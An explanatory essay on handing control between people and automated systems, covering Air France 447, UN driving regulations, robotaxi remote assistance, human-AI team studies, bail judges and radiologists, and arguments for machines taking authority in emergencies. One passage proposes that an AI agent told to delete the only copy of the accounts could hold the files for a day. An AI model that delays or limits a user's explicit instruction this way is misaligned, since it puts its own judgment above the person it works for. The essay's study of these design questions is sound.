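The aircraft was flying normally, and the crew needed only to keep its pitch and engine power near their previous settings until the readings returned, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed until it stalled, meaning the wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

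When the A330's computers lost reliable airspeed data, they also switched to a mode that lacks the aircraft's normal protection against stalling. The crew therefore took over an aircraft that was easier to mishandle than the one they were used to flying.

A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings that triggered the warning as invalid, and it stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. When one of them later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, which discouraged the action that could have saved the aircraft.

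The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he could not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the handover, killing everyone on board.

The BEA found that the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings. They had not trained for that problem, or for flying the aircraft by hand, at high altitude. The aircraft displayed no explicit message that the speeds disagreed. Guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and came back several times, and may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. The BEA's recommendations included more training in manual flying and a review of how the bars and the stall warning worked.

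The accident shows that a machine can detect its limit, signal it and get a fast response without giving people the information they need to fly. The crew could tell from the autopilot's disconnection that they had control, but they also needed to know why, and that the aircraft was flying normally for the moment. Other crews had come through similar blockages safely, so the accident does not show that pilots can't cope with such a handover.

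### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for conditionally automated cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

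The car must recognise every situation in which it has to return control. It then issues what the regulation calls a transition demand and keeps driving while it waits for an answer. If the driver does not respond, events at 130 km/h could unfold as follows:

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Warns by light and by sound or vibration, and suspends entertainment on its built-in screens |
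| By 4 seconds | Strengthens the warning and adds vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Switches on its hazard lights and begins to brake |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a stop |

At 130 km/h, the car covers about 361 metres in the first ten seconds. It then begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, the regulation's term for the stop, with a target of braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping takes another nine seconds and 163 metres, for a total of about 524 metres. The car may slow down during the first ten seconds, which would shorten the distance, and it may begin the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure.

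For planned events, such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop before it gets there. For unplanned events, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation's examples of unplanned events include road construction and missing lane markings, the two difficulties at the roadworks. A car that detects them 200 metres ahead cannot give its driver ten seconds at full speed, so it has to slow down or cope for a while with conditions beyond its normal limit. The regulation requires a car that can no longer detect the lane markings to follow an "appropriate trajectory" based on the surrounding traffic and the road. A safe handover therefore requires the car to have some ability in reserve and to request the takeover before that reserve runs out.

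The car also has to check on the driver, much as the 1951 air traffic report suggested machines should. It must prompt the driver to take over if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If fewer than two signs have confirmed this in the past 30 seconds, the car gives a warning, and at most 15 seconds later it issues a transition demand. These checks can establish that the driver is awake and in the seat, but not that the driver understands the traffic. Suspending the built-in screens also doesn't prevent the driver from using a phone.

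The regulation partly separates touching the wheel from being ready to drive. If the driver only takes hold of the wheel after a request, the system may switch off only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example from their gaze. But a driver can also take over by turning the wheel firmly, or by braking or accelerating while holding it. The force needed to override the steering depends partly on whether the driver seems attentive.

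The experiments suggest that ten seconds is a reasonable allowance for most drivers, and the car stops automatically if the driver does not respond. The rules offer less protection when a driver responds quickly but wrongly, as the pilot of flight 447 did. Once the driver takes over, the lane-keeping system is off and the automatic stop no longer applies, though separate safety systems such as emergency braking must stay on.

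### The newer UN rules

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must show that it poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must have audited procedures for managing safety, record data in each vehicle and report how their systems perform on the road. Related amendments adapt existing regulations to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

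There are two texts because countries approve vehicles under two different treaties. GlobalAutoRegs lists the texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), both rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers therefore have more freedom than under Regulation 157, which sets fixed intervals of four and ten seconds, but much depends on how strictly authorities examine the evidence.

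Regulation 185 has probably not taken effect yet. In June, UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month later, while *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits the treaty procedure better, because Regulation 157 entered into force six months after countries were formally notified, and the notice for Regulation 185 (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July 2026. Countries can still decline to apply the new regulation.

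China, which helped draft the global rules, is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standards will also strengthen requirements for training and informing users, to help prevent misuse.

### Why some carmakers are stepping back

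In 2023, Mercedes-Benz became the first company to get approval for a Level 3 system in the United States. Its Drive Pilot let drivers look away from the road, but at first only below about 40 miles per hour and in suitable traffic and weather, which mostly meant motorway jams. The company no longer offers it in the updated S-Class in America.

Jörg Burzer, Mercedes's chief technology officer, told Road & Track that the company may have launched Level 3 too early, according to *賓士認Level 3推出太早*, a November 2026 report by Taiwan's TVBS. The main problem was that customers could seldom use it. To be worthwhile, the system would need better sensors and would have to work at higher speeds and on more kinds of road. Mercedes has turned instead to Level 2++, the industry's unofficial name for driver assistance that can change lanes, turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights. It doesn't expect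 to offer Level 4 until after 2030. BMW is also giving up Level 3 for now, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, published the same month.

Burzer explains the change in terms of usefulness, not the danger of handovers, and the change does not remove that danger. A Level 2++ car does more of the driving on more kinds of road, but the driver must watch constantly and be ready to step in without a request. Bainbridge and Norman thought people do this kind of supervision badly.

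General Motors objects to the handover itself. It plans to equip the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ with a system that lets drivers look away on motorways, then extend it to its full-size pickups and SUVs. "We are not developing L3 autonomy," its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, said in October 2026 (quoted in Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). In Anderson's view, the numbered levels look like a smooth progression, but there is a gap between systems that need a person to be ready and systems that do not. GM wants to move directly from the first kind to the second.

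The first version may still involve handovers. According to reports from 2025, a person would have to take over at motorway exits and in complicated city traffic. Exits are predictable, so the car can alert the driver several minutes ahead. Safety depends on whether the car can manage without the driver if nobody responds. GM's test vehicles carry duplicate steering, braking and 12-volt power systems, which a car needs if the driver may not take over after a breakdown.

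Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* reports that Volkswagen plans to put Level 3 in customers' cars in China in the second half of 2027, starting with the ID. Unyx 06 and 07. It is developing the software with the Chinese firm Horizon Robotics. Volkswagen's chief executive, Oliver Blume, described China as one of the group's main centres for software and automated driving, and said the partnership would help the group develop such systems and use them more widely.

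### Handing over gradually

Instead of handing over control suddenly, a car can share control with the driver and reduce its help over several seconds. Regulation 157 allows a limited version of this. After the lane-keeping system switches off, the car may keep correcting the steering and gradually reduce its help, so that the driver gets used to the task again.

Steering support after a handover helps during the half-minute or so in which drivers are steering but not yet steadily. It works best when the car can still track the road, as it can when approaching a motorway exit on a clear day. When a car hands over at roadworks because it has lost the lane, the support can make steering harder. If the car follows a seam in the tarmac, its corrections will push the wheel the wrong way while the driver is still working out where to steer. A designer would have to withdraw the support early in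 such cases.

Gradual transfer can smooth the end of a handover, but it also needs a driver who is already awake and has their hands on the wheel.

### Stopping without the driver

A car that can always reach a safe stop by itself does not depend on anyone's reaction time. The driver can take over to avoid a delay, but the car can stop safely even if the driver is asleep. Level 4 systems work on this principle, and the minimum risk manoeuvre in Regulation 157 applies it as a last resort.

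Stopping can also be dangerous, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is an obstacle to everyone behind it. Under Regulation 157, a system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes while coming to a stop, to reach a hard shoulder or another safer place. If it can't do so safely, it stops in its own lane. Finding a good place to stop uses the same cameras and software that may have caused the problem, so a system that relies on stopping needs backup sensors and controls.

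An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but it can sometimes hold a safe, steady state. On flight 447, holding the existing pitch and power would have kept the aircraft safe while the pilots worked out what had failed. Designers of a machine that cannot stop can look for such a state and have the machine maintain it during the handover, provided that maintaining it does not depend on the faulty readings.

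### Asking remote staff for advice

Robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat, so some get help from people elsewhere. Waymo, the largest American operator, described its approach in 2024. When a car meets something it can't interpret, such as an ambiguous arrangement of traffic cones, it can send a question and its camera views to a remote worker, who might tell it which lanes are closed or propose a path. The car treats the answer as advice, combines it with its own sensor data, and does all the steering and braking itself.

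The car passes a decision about the scene to a remote worker but still does the driving, which avoids most of the problems of taking over a moving vehicle. The worker does not need to regain a feel for the controls, and a delay in the connection does not affect the steering. The car can often wait for the answer while stopped. Remote staff also handle such questions all day, whereas a driver might get one request a year.

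Advice from remote workers can still be wrong. In January 2024 a Waymo car in San Francisco went through a red light after a remote worker missed the signal and told it to proceed. Letting the car keep control helps only if its software can recognise bad advice and reject it. But software that rejects advice more readily will also reject more good advice when the car's sensors misread a situation.

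Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But some cars asked staff to confirm it was safe to go, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer, so cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. The simple rule for when to ask assumes that the burden of each question is fixed, but during the power cut every extra question delayed the answers to the others. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

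## Whether people and machines together do better than either alone

Even a smooth handover from car to driver helps only if the driver then steers better than the car would have. Designers who build machines to yield control assume that a person has something to add. Researchers have tested this assumption in hundreds of experiments, mostly on desk tasks.

### What a joint gain requires

Suppose a person and a program answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to follow would score 96 per cent. If they make errors on the same questions, they always give the same answer, and choosing between them still gives a score of 80 per cent.

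A person and a program that make different errors do better together than alone only if someone can tell, better than chance, whose judgment to follow when they disagree. If each is right on 80 per cent of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 64 per cent and they disagree on 32 per cent. Settling each disagreement by coin toss gives a score of 64 + 16 = 80 per cent, the same as either alone. Picking the right side three times out of four raises the score to 88 per cent.

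Choosing between the two answers is harder when one partner is much stronger. If the program is right 90 per cent of the time and the person 70 per cent, again with independent errors, only the program is right on 27 per cent of questions and only the person on 7 per cent. To match the program's score, the chooser has to pick the right side in 27 of every 34 disagreements, or 79 per cent. The chooser is usually the person, who would have to give up their own answer in most disagreements.

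A real team can occasionally beat the ideal chooser. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when a question has more than two possible answers, a person and an AI that exchange information may settle on one that neither proposed at first.

### What experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed, which gave 370 comparisons in total. The paper reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

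Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64, a fairly large effect. But they did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. The result depended strongly on the task and on who was stronger:

| Comparisons | Combination against the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creative tasks | +0.19 |
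| Person stronger alone | +0.46 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally between a person and an AI, since the person can decide what a picture should show and leave the routine detail to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person usually made the final choice.

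One research team used the same experimental design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Another explanation is that when the two disagree, a weaker partner with the final say has to back down much more often.

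The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The experiments also predate the leading language models and mostly used programs that sort cases into classes, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

### Results with newer models

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, collecting 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers by late October 2026. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell short of the better of the two, person or AI, by 0.35, or by 0.20 once the researchers left out the most unusual experiments.

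The new collection shares almost no studies with the old one, so the agreement between them is good evidence that the problem is not specific to older software. It is weaker evidence about the newest models, because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear. The agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage in what they call a sanity check.

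People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This supports the idea behind function allocation, but dividing the work was one of many factors tested, with no correction for the number of tests. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the others in other ways.

Individual studies from 2026 have produced mixed results. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with help from both a conventional planning algorithm and a language model scored 0.534 on average. The better of the two alternatives, a person with only the algorithm and the language model with only the algorithm, scored 0.484, so the full combination scored about 10 per cent higher.

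*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no gain from combining human and machine forecasts of how new ventures would turn out. Combining the best human expert's forecasts with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone, and neither did any other pairing of a person with a model. Mixing a strong forecaster with a weaker one generally made the forecasts worse. The researchers combined the forecasts afterwards, so the experts had no chance to question or correct the model.

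### Why radiologists did not improve on average

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) investigated why help from an accurate machine can fail to make experts more accurate. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. In some cases the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and in others they also saw an AI's estimates of how likely various conditions were, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' assessments with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

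The AI, which used only the image, was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Its estimates brought the radiologists' estimates about 18 per cent closer to its own, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked. The researchers calculated that someone who combined a typical radiologist's reading with the AI's estimate in the best possible way would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists. The radiologists missed this gain because they combined the two badly, in a way that the researchers summarised with an equation:

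log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. An ideal reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1, and would count as evidence only what the AI added to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its estimate as independent of their own, even though both came from the same image.

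Suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40 per cent. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is 30 per cent. Because that is well above the usual 10 per cent, the equation treats it as further evidence of disease and raises the radiologist's estimate to about 50 per cent. But the AI detected only what the radiologist had already seen, so the estimate should not have gone up.

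The researchers show that underweighting the AI's predictions would not by itself make radiologists less accurate, because they would still adjust their judgments in the right direction, only too little, but counting the same evidence twice can. In the experiment, the AI's help improved accuracy when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent and reduced it when the prediction was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

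Agarwal and colleagues then used their data to find the best way to assign each case, based on the AI's estimate, to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI's help. For the condition they examined most closely, the best policy rarely paired a radiologist with the AI. Even when a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, radiologists handled only 51 per cent of cases, and they read most of those without the AI. Compared with having a radiologist read every case unaided, the policy could reduce the harm from wrong decisions and save $4.90 of the roughly $10 that a radiologist's time cost per case.

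This is similar to learning to defer, and it suggests that a machine may do better to hand over an uncertain case completely than to add a doubtful prediction. As with CoDoC, though, the evidence comes from past cases, not clinical use, and the AI was an academic system from 2019. About 48 per cent of the radiologists improved with its help, so better training might make assisted reading worthwhile.

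### Judges who override risk scores

American courts provide evidence from real decisions. Before trial, a judge decides whether to release the defendant, often with the help of an algorithm that estimates the risk of misconduct, such as missing a court date or committing a new crime. It is hard to tell whether judges improve on the algorithm, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

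*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates how much misconduct would have occurred in a large mid-Atlantic city if the algorithm had chosen which defendants to release. The estimate relies on cases having been assigned to judges almost at random. Lenient judges release some of the defendants whom strict judges would detain, so it is possible to observe how such defendants behave. The paper compares each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone does not count as poor prediction.

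The NBER summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that judges overrode 12 per cent of an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain them. These overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

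The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They used the recorded information in much the same way as their colleagues, but differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for serious violence, and they were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups had similar amounts of experience, so a court could not identify the better judges by seniority.

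In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues studied whether an algorithm improved a judge's decisions about cash bail, a deposit that the defendant must pay to be released. They randomly chose the cases in which the judge, in Dane County, Wisconsin, would see the algorithm's risk score and recommendation. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following them automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made.

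The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because an algorithm can rank defendants well by risk and still have a badly chosen cut-off. In the Wisconsin cases where the judge decided without the score, the algorithm would have required cash bail 36 per cent of the time, while the judge required it 25 per cent of the time. Many of the algorithm's errors were cases where it would have required bail from people who would not have offended. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted that strictness against the algorithm, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed its effect by holding the release rate fixed.

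People sometimes override a machine's prediction for reasons other than accuracy. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study of sentencing in Virginia by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. Judges there were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores, and relied on the scores less over time. Youth predicts reoffending, but a judge may also see it as a reason for mercy. Counting that leniency as an error assumes that the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime. A similar assumption is safer for the bail decisions, because the law required those judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

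Risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on decisions in the courts that researchers have studied, according to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence on when the overrides help.

### Whether working with AI erodes skill

A person who relies on a machine for years may have less to contribute when it yields control. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, sometimes with the help of AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such a system after they had begun using one.

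*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, 795 in the three months before an AI system was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the result may partly reflect differences between the patients in the two periods, the season, or some other change at the clinics. The review found no other direct evidence of skill loss.

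Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
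|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. Neither group was clearly better or worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors gained practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also performed few examinations in the last phase.

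Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may reflect a temporary effect. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the second period, and may have searched less carefully when it was off. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A real but smaller loss is also possible, since a fall of 11 to 24 per cent in the odds of finding a growth lies within both studies' confidence intervals, although the studies counted different kinds of growth.

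Airlines treat the loss of skill as a known risk. Communications of the ACM describes how they train pilots with simulated faults, so that pilots practise diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand. A clinic could similarly have doctors do some examinations without AI, but if the AI finds more polyps, the patients in those examinations would be more likely to have a polyp missed.

### What people add when the machine is more accurate

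As machines improve, people can add less to their accuracy, even if they always choose correctly between their own answer and the machine's. Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent of the program's. Choosing perfectly would raise accuracy by 7 percentage points if the program is right 90 per cent of the time, but by only 0.7 points if it is right 99 per cent of the time. In the second case, the person would have to choose correctly in about 98 per cent of disagreements just to match the program's accuracy, so having someone review every answer would probably reduce accuracy.

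One response is to follow the more accurate machine and set one's own reasons aside. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, objects that the machine's answer may not account for something the user knows, and that the machine is often too opaque for the user to tell. Lange would have people follow a reliable AI by default, except when the question is outside the field where the AI has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a relevant reason that the AI probably did not account for.

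These exceptions are sensible, but the last is easy to abuse. Most of the bail judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but made worse decisions by using it. Lange also wants people to weigh the AI's output together with their own reasons, partly to maintain their expertise, but the radiologists did this and gained nothing on average.

People can contribute local knowledge without being more accurate overall. The clinical history helped the radiologists because it included facts that the image did not show, such as whether a patient had a persistent cough. A designer can ask people for such facts instead of a verdict, and let the program combine them with the image. This advantage may not last, because privacy rules and the work of preparing the records had kept the clinical history out of the AI's training data, and neither obstacle is necessarily permanent.

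Choosing goals is different, because better predictions don't settle what to aim for. A risk score may establish that a defendant has a 35 per cent chance of reoffending, but whether that is high enough to justify detention depends on how a society weighs a crime against detaining someone who would not have committed one. An AI agent might predict better than any employee which old files a company will need again, but the company has to decide how much risk of deleting a file it needs it will accept to free up space.

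Even an accurate prediction of consent cannot replace it. If a program correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation, the surgeon still has to ask, because the patient has not yet agreed. An agent that correctly guesses its user would let it read private messages must also ask first.

Another reason to keep people in charge, according to Communications of the ACM, is that it makes clear who is accountable, even for predictions that a machine can make more accurately. This argument is weaker when it is used to justify letting people override individual predictions. If most overrides make the results worse, the people affected suffer more mistakes for the sake of clear accountability. A court could instead hold officials accountable for choosing the algorithm, setting its cut-off and deciding when judges may depart from it.

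The rules for when a machine should ask a person are mostly based on which of them is more likely to be right. Under those rules, a machine that was accurate enough would never ask. Questions about goals and consent need a separate rule that has the machine ask because the decision belongs to someone else, however confident the machine is about the facts.

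## When the machine should keep or take control

Billings wanted pilots to have final authority because they are responsible for the flight. This assumes that they can use it. A pilot who has fainted, or a driver who looks up from a phone one second before impact, cannot act in time, and a machine that waits for instructions will not prevent a crash.

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) argues that machines must sometimes take authority without asking. The argument, which is based on a comparison of probabilities, concerns level 6 and above of the levels of automation that Sheridan helped devise, where the machine can act without approval.

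### Warning the driver or braking for them

In the first case, the vehicle in front slows sharply. A computer judges whether the situation is dangerous and whether the driver is already braking. If it detects danger and no braking, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes itself. Either judgement can be wrong. Under the model's assumptions, the two errors are independent, and the warning and the brakes always work once triggered.

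When the danger is real and the driver is not braking:

chance that a warning prevents the crash = d × n × r

chance that automatic braking prevents the crash = d × n

Suppose the computer has a 95 per cent chance (d) of recognising the danger and a 98 per cent chance (n) of noticing the driver's inaction, and the driver has a 60 per cent chance (r) of responding properly to a warning. A warning then prevents about 56 per cent of crashes (d × n × r), and automatic braking about 93 per cent (d × n). Since r can't exceed 100 per cent, a warning can never prevent more crashes than braking. The computer's errors don't change this, because they reduce both figures by the same proportion.

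False alarms are equally common whether the computer warns the driver or brakes automatically, but a needless warning is annoying, whereas needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. The computer could reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. Automatic braking can wait longer because the driver doesn't have to react.

The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, because the model counts every correctly triggered stop as a success. The model also compares only crashes prevented and does not subtract the harm from needless braking. It therefore shows that automatic braking works better than a warning in a real emergency, but not that a car with automatic braking is safer overall.

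A simplified example includes both kinds of harm. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a danger is real and a 50 per cent chance that the person will not respond in time. The loss is 100 if nobody acts on a real danger, and a needless intervention costs 20. Assume that the machine steps in only if the person does not, that its intervention always works, and that the person never reacts to a false alarm. Then:

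expected saving from intervening = 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40

expected cost of intervening = 0.2 × 20 = 4

Letting the machine intervene is clearly better here, but that depends on how often the person fails to respond and how often the alarms are real. If the person fails to respond only 5 per cent of the time, the saving falls to 4, which equals the cost. If only one alarm in twenty is real, the saving is 2.5 and the cost is 19, so the machine should leave the decision to the person, even though the person misses half the real dangers.

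### Preventing something the driver wants to do

In Inagaki and Sheridan's second case, the driver is about to change lanes when the computer detects a faster vehicle approaching in the next lane. The computer can sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder (soft protection), or temporarily ignore the driver's steering (hard protection).

By the same reasoning, hard protection prevents the most collisions but also does the most harm when the computer is wrong, because the driver cannot make a safe and perhaps necessary lane change. With soft protection, a determined driver can still steer into the next lane.

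In simulator experiments that Inagaki ran with two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, although it prevented more accidents than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The drivers were reluctant even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Drivers of real cars, whose computers can make mistakes, would have more reason to object.

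An AI agent could also use a form of soft protection. If a user orders it to delete the only copy of the accounts, it could hold the files for a day and tell the user how to delete them immediately. The user would keep final control but would need to take one extra step to delete the files right away.

### The take-off decision

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes an earlier analysis of a harder decision. An aircraft is accelerating down the runway when the pilot gets an engine failure alert. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise take off and make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to stop if necessary.

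The model makes three assumptions:

- The sensor can give a false alert.
- The pilot can misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike may feel like an engine failure, or can hesitate because the evidence is unclear.
- Wrong and late decisions both cause losses, and their size depends on the situation.

The analysis then compares the expected loss, given that an alert has sounded, when the pilot decides and when the computer does.

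Neither the pilot nor the computer is better at every speed. Far below V1, the pilot should decide. Very close to V1, if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed, the computer should decide. In between, the better choice depends on the circumstances. Inagaki therefore rejects both full automation of the decision and permanent human authority. The result is a proof about the model, so an airline would still need realistic figures for false alerts, hesitation and losses before setting the speed at which authority should pass to the computer.

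The words "engine failure" mean "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots sometimes misinterpret them. Inagaki proposed displaying "Abort" or "Go" instead. In his experiments with Yuji Takae and Neville Moray, decisions were less accurate with the improved display than when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

Another compromise is to let people turn on the automation when they want it. The engineer William Rouse objected that people who most need help have the least attention to spare for requesting it. Inagaki reviews laboratory experiments with mixed results. In one, tired participants were less likely to turn on automation that would have helped them. In another, participants managed their resources more efficiently if they chose when to use automation. Automatic takeover seems most useful when the workload rises suddenly.

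### Accidents on both sides

In 1995 a Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, when its crew lost track of their position among the mountains. When a warning to pull up sounded, the pilot immediately applied full thrust and climbed steeply, but he had left the speed brakes extended, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki (2005) argues in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, since a pilot would hardly ever want full thrust and speed brakes together. The computer had the information it needed to do this, but did not act because nobody had instructed it to.

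Who has final authority over one vehicle can also affect people in another. In 2002 two aircraft were on course to collide over southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems issued coordinated advice for one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew descended, but the second followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend too, and the aircraft collided. Each pilot had the authority to disregard the advice, but it could work reliably only if both crews followed it.

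Accidents also support the case for human authority. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. As that mode required, the autopilot commanded a climb while the pilot pushed the nose down to land. The autopilot corrected for the pilot's efforts as if they were a disturbance, applying more force until the aircraft stalled and crashed.

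Inagaki proposed that people approve certain life-saving actions in advance, so that the machine can act in an emergency without asking again. Inagaki also proposed adding a level 6.5 to the scale of automation, at which the machine tells the person what it is about to do and then does it immediately. The announcement leaves no time for discussion, but it may prevent the person from resisting a manoeuvre they do not understand.

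### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has put a version of this idea into its fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which prevents pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

Warnings had not solved the problem of ground collisions, and extra training had not helped. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain that a warning had to sound early enough for a pilot to react, so it often sounded when the pilot didn't need it, and pilots learned to ignore it. Other pilots missed warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious.

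Auto GCAS uses satellite navigation to place the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. When there is barely enough room left for that escape, the system performs it, then returns control. The pilot can override the system. Because it acts after the pilot can no longer avoid the crash, it rarely interrupts a pilot deliberately flying low.

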